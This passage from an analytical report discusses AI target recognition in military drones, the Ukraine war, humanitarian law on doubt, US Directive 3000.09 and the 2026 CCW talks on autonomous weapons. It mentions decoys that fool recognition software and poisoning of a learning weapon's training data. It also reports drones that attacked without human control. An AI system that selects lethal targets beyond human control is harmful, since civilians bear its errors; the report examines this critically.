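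Decoys exploit the opposite error. An inflatable tank looks like a member of a known class, so a lower threshold makes the software more likely to accept it. Training on pictures of decoys might help with familiar designs, but an opponent can make new ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that an opponent's camouflage and deception could also distort the training data of a weapon that continues to learn in use. The article adds that the recent drones in Ukraine are not known to learn in this way.

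### When the radio link fails

Armies put recognition software on drones mainly because of jamming, which blocks the radio link to the pilot and often makes an ordinary drone crash. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that machine vision lets a drone store an image of its target and follow the target even if it moves. The pilot chooses the target while the link still works, and the software flies the last stretch, which Breaking Defense (2025) puts at 100 to 1,000 metres.

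In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without this help. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on a warehouse where Russian drone operators were thought to be hiding. Jamming had stopped two ordinary drones. A third, a semi-autonomous Bumblebee, lost contact with its pilots near the ground but still hit the wall they had selected.

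Bondar writes in a CSIS report that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. But the commander who found his tests inconclusive says a skilled pilot with good equipment can also reach 80%. These figures mainly measure how often a drone reaches a target that a person has chosen, so they don't show how often software would choose the right target.

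The extra cost may not be worthwhile either. In June 2025 a Ukrainian soldier told Homeland Security Newswire that he would rather have three standard drones than one with AI. But if a standard drone hits 15% of the time and failures are independent, at least one of three will hit 39% of the time, far below the 75% in the middle of the CSIS range for one AI drone. Three standard drones would be more likely to score a hit only if each hit more than about 37% of the time. Jamming lowers their chances further because it can stop all three at once.

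Drones can also avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. This lets a person stay in control until impact, but the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches.

Jamming near the target is therefore a good argument for software that follows an object the pilot has chosen, but a weaker one for software that chooses the object itself. The case for letting software choose is stronger over long distances, where a pilot may lose contact before seeing any target. Azhnyuk also argues that machines decide so much faster than people that a country which refuses to use them will lose to one that does. Others say that a weapon able to examine its target, even imperfectly, is safer than a shell or unguided bomb that falls on whatever is there. In practice, that depends on whether the weapon can recognise reasons not to attack, which a list of targets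 does not include.

### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine said in 2025 that a human must make any decision to strike. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine's systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. The Fourth Law still says the same of its drones. In a test that NPR watched for *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving, then let go of the controls while the drone flew to it.

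Ukraine has reportedly gone further. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 and attacked without human control. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report, says the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. It calls the mission a one-off and adds "if true". The claim comes from a developer, and Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI drones in Ukraine.

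If the account is accurate, it is little evidence of whether the software can recognise soldiers, because a drone set to attack everything needs hardly any recognition. The people who sent it had to judge in advance that nobody in the area was a civilian, a prisoner or one of their own troops.

The second claim comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister. He told The New York Times in late July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. He said the drones had aimed at fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. As minister, he was in a position to know about the tests, but he was also a prominent advocate of autonomous weapons. Drones without a video link may also leave little evidence of whom they killed.

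A third case, the Hornet, shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a person or the software chooses the target. Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026) cites a weapons expert who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them to Russian military targets as they find them. But Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* cites a Ukrainian military analyst who says the Hornet has a satellite link to its operator and uses its software to stay on target when a steep dive breaks the connection. Both may be right, because the same drone could work either way depending on its settings and whether the link holds.

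## What the law asks of a weapon that is unsure

International humanitarian law, which governs how people may fight a war, applies to a drone that chooses its own target as it does to any other weapon. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Several of these rules deal with doubt about what a target is, though none mentions software.

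### The treaty rules

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 36 | A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances |
| 48 | Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives |
| 50 | In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian |
| 52 | In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use |
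| 57 | Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not |

Article 52 also defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A working enemy tank normally meets both conditions, but a truck may not.

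The presumption in article 52 is hard to apply to unfamiliar objects because it covers doubt about how someone is using an object that is normally civilian. A weapon that cannot distinguish a combine harvester from a missile launcher cannot determine whether the object is normally civilian, and so whether the presumption applies. Article 57 covers this case because it requires the attacker to verify that the target is military, which is rarely possible when nobody has identified the object.

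A presumption about doubt is also useless if nothing registers the doubt. The three-class network in the first section gave a combine harvester a score of 93.6% for "tank", so a weapon relying on it might attack the harvester without registering any doubt. But the law places duties on people and states, not on machines. A commander who knows from tests that a weapon accepts 40% of unfamiliar vehicles as targets has reason to doubt its identifications, even when its scores are high.

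Lawyers judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. Woodcock and Dorsey stress that commanders are also judged on risks they should have known about. They also worry that fast AI-assisted campaigns will gradually lower expectations of what is reasonable. A post on Opinio Juris argues that technology can raise the standard instead, because a precaution may become obligatory once it is feasible. On that view, a drone that could circle a vehicle and look again may have to do so.

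### Which states the protocol binds

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, among them Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye are not parties either. The protocol therefore binds both sides in the war in Ukraine, but did not bind the United States when it struck the school at Minab.

States outside the protocol must still follow customary law, the unwritten rules that states consistently observe and accept as binding. The United States accepts distinction and feasible precautions as customary law, but it has been less willing to accept the presumption. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* of 2015 denied that customary law contained such a presumption. Under a July 2023 revision, attackers must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that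 they are military objectives. The revision did not specify how strong that information must be.

Parties to the protocol also disagree about how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after the available information has been assessed. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops.

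### What the presumption requires of a machine

To comply with these rules, an autonomous weapon needs an "unknown" answer that stops the attack. Uber's software had the label "other" but disregarded most objects that received it, and the crew of the USS Gettysburg saw "unknown" on their screens and fired anyway. A weapon could hold fire and refer the decision to a person. If it has no radio link, it needs a safe way to end its mission, because a drone carrying explosives cannot wait indefinitely. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from a UN group of experts, lists self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation as options.

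The designers must also choose a threshold for firing. Under Chow's rule, if a wrongful attack is fifty times as bad as letting a real target go, the weapon should fire only when the object is at least 98% likely to be a real target. A softmax percentage cannot be used as that probability because it does not allow for objects of unknown classes.

Finally, somebody has to test the weapon on kinds of object that the engineers left out of training. Suppose it correctly rejects all $n$ of the types withheld. If those types are a random sample of what it will meet, the reviewers can be 95% confident that the share of unfamiliar types it would accept is below

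$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is 26% with 10 types, 5% with 60, and 1% with 300. A thousand pictures of one truck still count as one type, because they give little information about how the weapon would treat a different vehicle. The usual MSTAR test has only ten types. Even 300 types would not give a firm guarantee, because an opponent's next missile launcher is not a random draw.

Article 36 requires a review but doesn't prescribe any such test. No international body checks the reviews, states don't have to publish them, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure. The wording lets reviewers approve a weapon for some circumstances and reject it for others, for example by allowing its use at sea but not near towns.

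Retraining can invalidate a review because it may change which unfamiliar objects the software accepts. The 2025 draft called for a new review after any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies or selects targets. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, France and the United States both described this issue as unresolved, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

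### Can a number express legal doubt?

No treaty sets a percentage for how sure an attacker must be of a target. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. But software that decides by itself has to compare a score with a threshold, which an engineer or commander has to choose.

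Two weapons can be equally likely to be right about a target even though only one has done anything to verify it. Suppose that 95% of the trucks on a certain road at night belong to the enemy's army. A weapon that attacked the first truck to come along, without examining it, would be 95% likely to be right. Another weapon, on a road with mixed traffic, might reach 95% because its camera showed a rocket launcher on the truck.

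Philosophers of law know this problem from civil trials. In L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. Any given spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet it seems wrong for a court to hold a spectator liable on that probability alone.

A percentage also doesn't show what else the attacker could have done. Suppose a weapon has marked 1,000 vehicles, each with a 95% chance of being a target, so that about 50 are not. A second look from another side would clear 40 of those 50 and wrongly clear 20 of the 950 targets. That leaves 940 vehicles, of which only 10, or about 1%, are not targets. If there was time for the second look, an attacker who skipped it failed to take a feasible precaution. But 95% might have been enough if the vehicles were about to fire.

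Engineers could program different thresholds for different circumstances, but they would have to foresee those circumstances, which is the closed-set problem again. The lawyer Michael Schmitt, who defends the legality of autonomous weapons, acknowledged in 2013 that software would have to measure doubt precisely and account for the particular situation.

Opinio Juris objects more generally that turning such judgments into thresholds narrows the commander's discretion and steers it towards the machine's choices. That danger is real, but lawyers can examine a stated threshold before anyone fires, which they cannot do with a soldier's unspoken sense of certainty. A threshold is most defensible as a minimum that must be met before the weapon attacks, in addition to the other duties. Even then, it works only if the probability is accurate for unfamiliar objects, and none of the scores in the earlier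 sections is generally accurate for them.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department reissued in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is similar to one the UN experts provisionally agreed on in November 2024.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on its use as well as its design. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement for the UN talks, gives the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a tank and fires at it, but it could count as autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find a tank.

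The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment beforehand by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, so a person does not have to approve every target.

Testing must be realistic and show that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request input from an operator. Developers must minimise failures that could lead to attacks on unintended targets, and retest after software changes. These rules give testers good grounds for using decoys and unfamiliar vehicles, but they don't specify how many types to withhold from training or set a maximum error rate.

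Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it, and both reviews include legal questions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden or very large attacks, provided they do not target people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt, although it made the kind of errors in 2003 that the directive aims to prevent.

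Writing from 2026 still treats the 2023 directive as current policy. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites it for the US definition, and Outlook India (2026), in an article published before the November conference, describes it as the established US framework. However, Opinio Juris reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. During the war with Iran, Hegseth also ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps. Neither step changes the directive's text, but a policy that relies on legal advice and careful review is weaker if fewer people can provide them.

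### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role in promoting humanitarian law, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit weapons whose target profile represents one or more people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

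The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. A bus that carries soldiers may be a lawful target, but it becomes a civilian object again when it returns to purely civilian use. A weapon with "bus" in its target profile could easily attack it after that change.

All weapons are unpredictable to some extent, which is one objection to banning unpredictable weapons. Artillery shells scatter, for example, and the law does not forbid artillery on that account. But gunners can measure the scatter on a firing range and expect similar results from the same shells in battle, which makes it much easier to plan around than an error rate that commanders cannot estimate. The experiments with withheld classes show that error rates on one set of unfamiliar objects can differ greatly from those on another.

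The ban on targeting people is open to different objections, but the ICRC has good reason to treat people as a special case. One objection is that a tank crew can surrender too, and a weapon that attacks tanks may not detect it. Another is that the ban would rule out a future machine that is better than soldiers at sparing civilians. But a tank is visibly military, while the difference between a soldier and a civilian may lie in what the person is doing or has just stopped doing, which a profile of a human shape doesn't include.

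### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. The United States likewise holds that humanitarian law applies to the use of any weapon, although it supports more work on how the existing rules apply.

The tank-seeking missile is a good example in support of this view. Its use may be lawful over a column of tanks and unlawful over a town, and the present rules are enough to distinguish the two cases. A new treaty could also cause confusion if states interpreted its terms differently, and it would not bind states that refused to join.

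Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) replies that a new treaty is needed to clarify and strengthen the law. Austria made a similar point at the September meeting, warning that many separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Existing law clearly prohibits a deliberate attack on a farmer in a combine harvester, but it doesn't specify how many unfamiliar vehicles an engineer should test, or how many wrong acceptances are too many. States could settle these questions in a shared technical standard instead of a treaty, but each government could still ignore the standard when it became inconvenient.

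### Frightened soldiers and empty deserts

Ronald Arkin, a US roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than people. A robot does not panic or seek revenge. It has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when a soldier would shoot first. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

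Arkin's claim is about what machines could do, and it is reasonable to compare them with soldiers' poor conduct. But a robot can hold fire when uncertain only if it detects its uncertainty, and software often fails to do this with unfamiliar objects. A frightened soldier may misjudge a farmer's intentions, but is unlikely to mistake a combine harvester for a tank at close range just because their training didn't include harvesters. Every copy of the software also makes the same mistake, although engineers can correct all the copies once they know about it.

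There is little public evidence from real wars on whether AI systems reduce civilian casualties. Opinio Juris describes the evidence that they do as poor and contested, and notes that outsiders cannot verify claims of precision without independent tests. A fair comparison would test soldiers and machines on the same scenes, including objects that neither had seen in training.

In 2013, Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher made the more limited argument that autonomous weapons with only a modest ability to recognise objects could still be lawful if people used them against distinctive targets in places with few civilians, such as tanks in a remote desert or warships on the high seas.

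The arithmetic supports them. The invented system in the section on radar images accepts 95% of targets and 40% of unfamiliar vehicles. In an area with 30 unfamiliar vehicles, 58% of its selections were wrong. In a desert with ten tanks and one unfamiliar vehicle, it would make on average 9.5 correct attacks and 0.4 wrong ones, so about 4% of its attacks would be wrong. Restricting the area reduces the share of wrong attacks here more than any likely improvement in the software would.

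The desert has to stay empty, however. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that at least one arrives within $t$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If a vehicle appears every ten hours on average, a weapon that searches for half an hour has about a 5% chance of encountering one, and a weapon that searches for a day has a 91% chance. The argument therefore supports short missions in areas that somebody has just checked, which is close to what the ICRC would allow. It does not support a drone that searches a city for propane tanks, as the one in Zaporizhzhia apparently did.

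### The text agreed in September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026.

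The definition took years to settle. Delegates disagreed in 2025 over the word "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Some thought it meant recognising objects that match a target profile, while others thought it could mean creating the profile. The second reading would have excluded many autonomous weapons, including a drone that searched for objects on a list written by engineers.

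Shortly before the definition was adopted, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained it in remarks recorded in a United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, not what its makers designed it for. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it a class of targets and it chooses which members to attack. The chair contrasted this with a specific group that people have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation. By this explanation, a drone that selects any propane tank it finds counts as autonomous.

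Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that participants at an informal meeting in January complained that agreed language on predictability and reliability was missing from the draft. The language was back by July. According to the ICRC, the July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and it called for tests in realistic and varied environments.

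On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed terms of humanitarian law, and added clarifications (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Armenia welcomed that version's safeguards on reliability. But the final text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

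People still had to be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, a related requirement that the chair's own summary mentions. Testers could read this as a reason to examine unfamiliar objects, but it is much less direct than a duty to show that target recognition is reliable. The July draft had already dropped the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and it contained no ban on targeting people.

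The report is not binding. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and that passages using "must" apply to each state only as far as its existing obligations go. A Lieber Institute article concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law.

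### The review conference in November

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that most wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead.

A News reports that the experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028. They are to continue work on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and, in 2028, recommend a legal form for the instrument. It could become a binding protocol, but any party can still block that.

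Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October (A News). The General Assembly decides by vote, so it could start negotiations without consensus, but a treaty made there would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.
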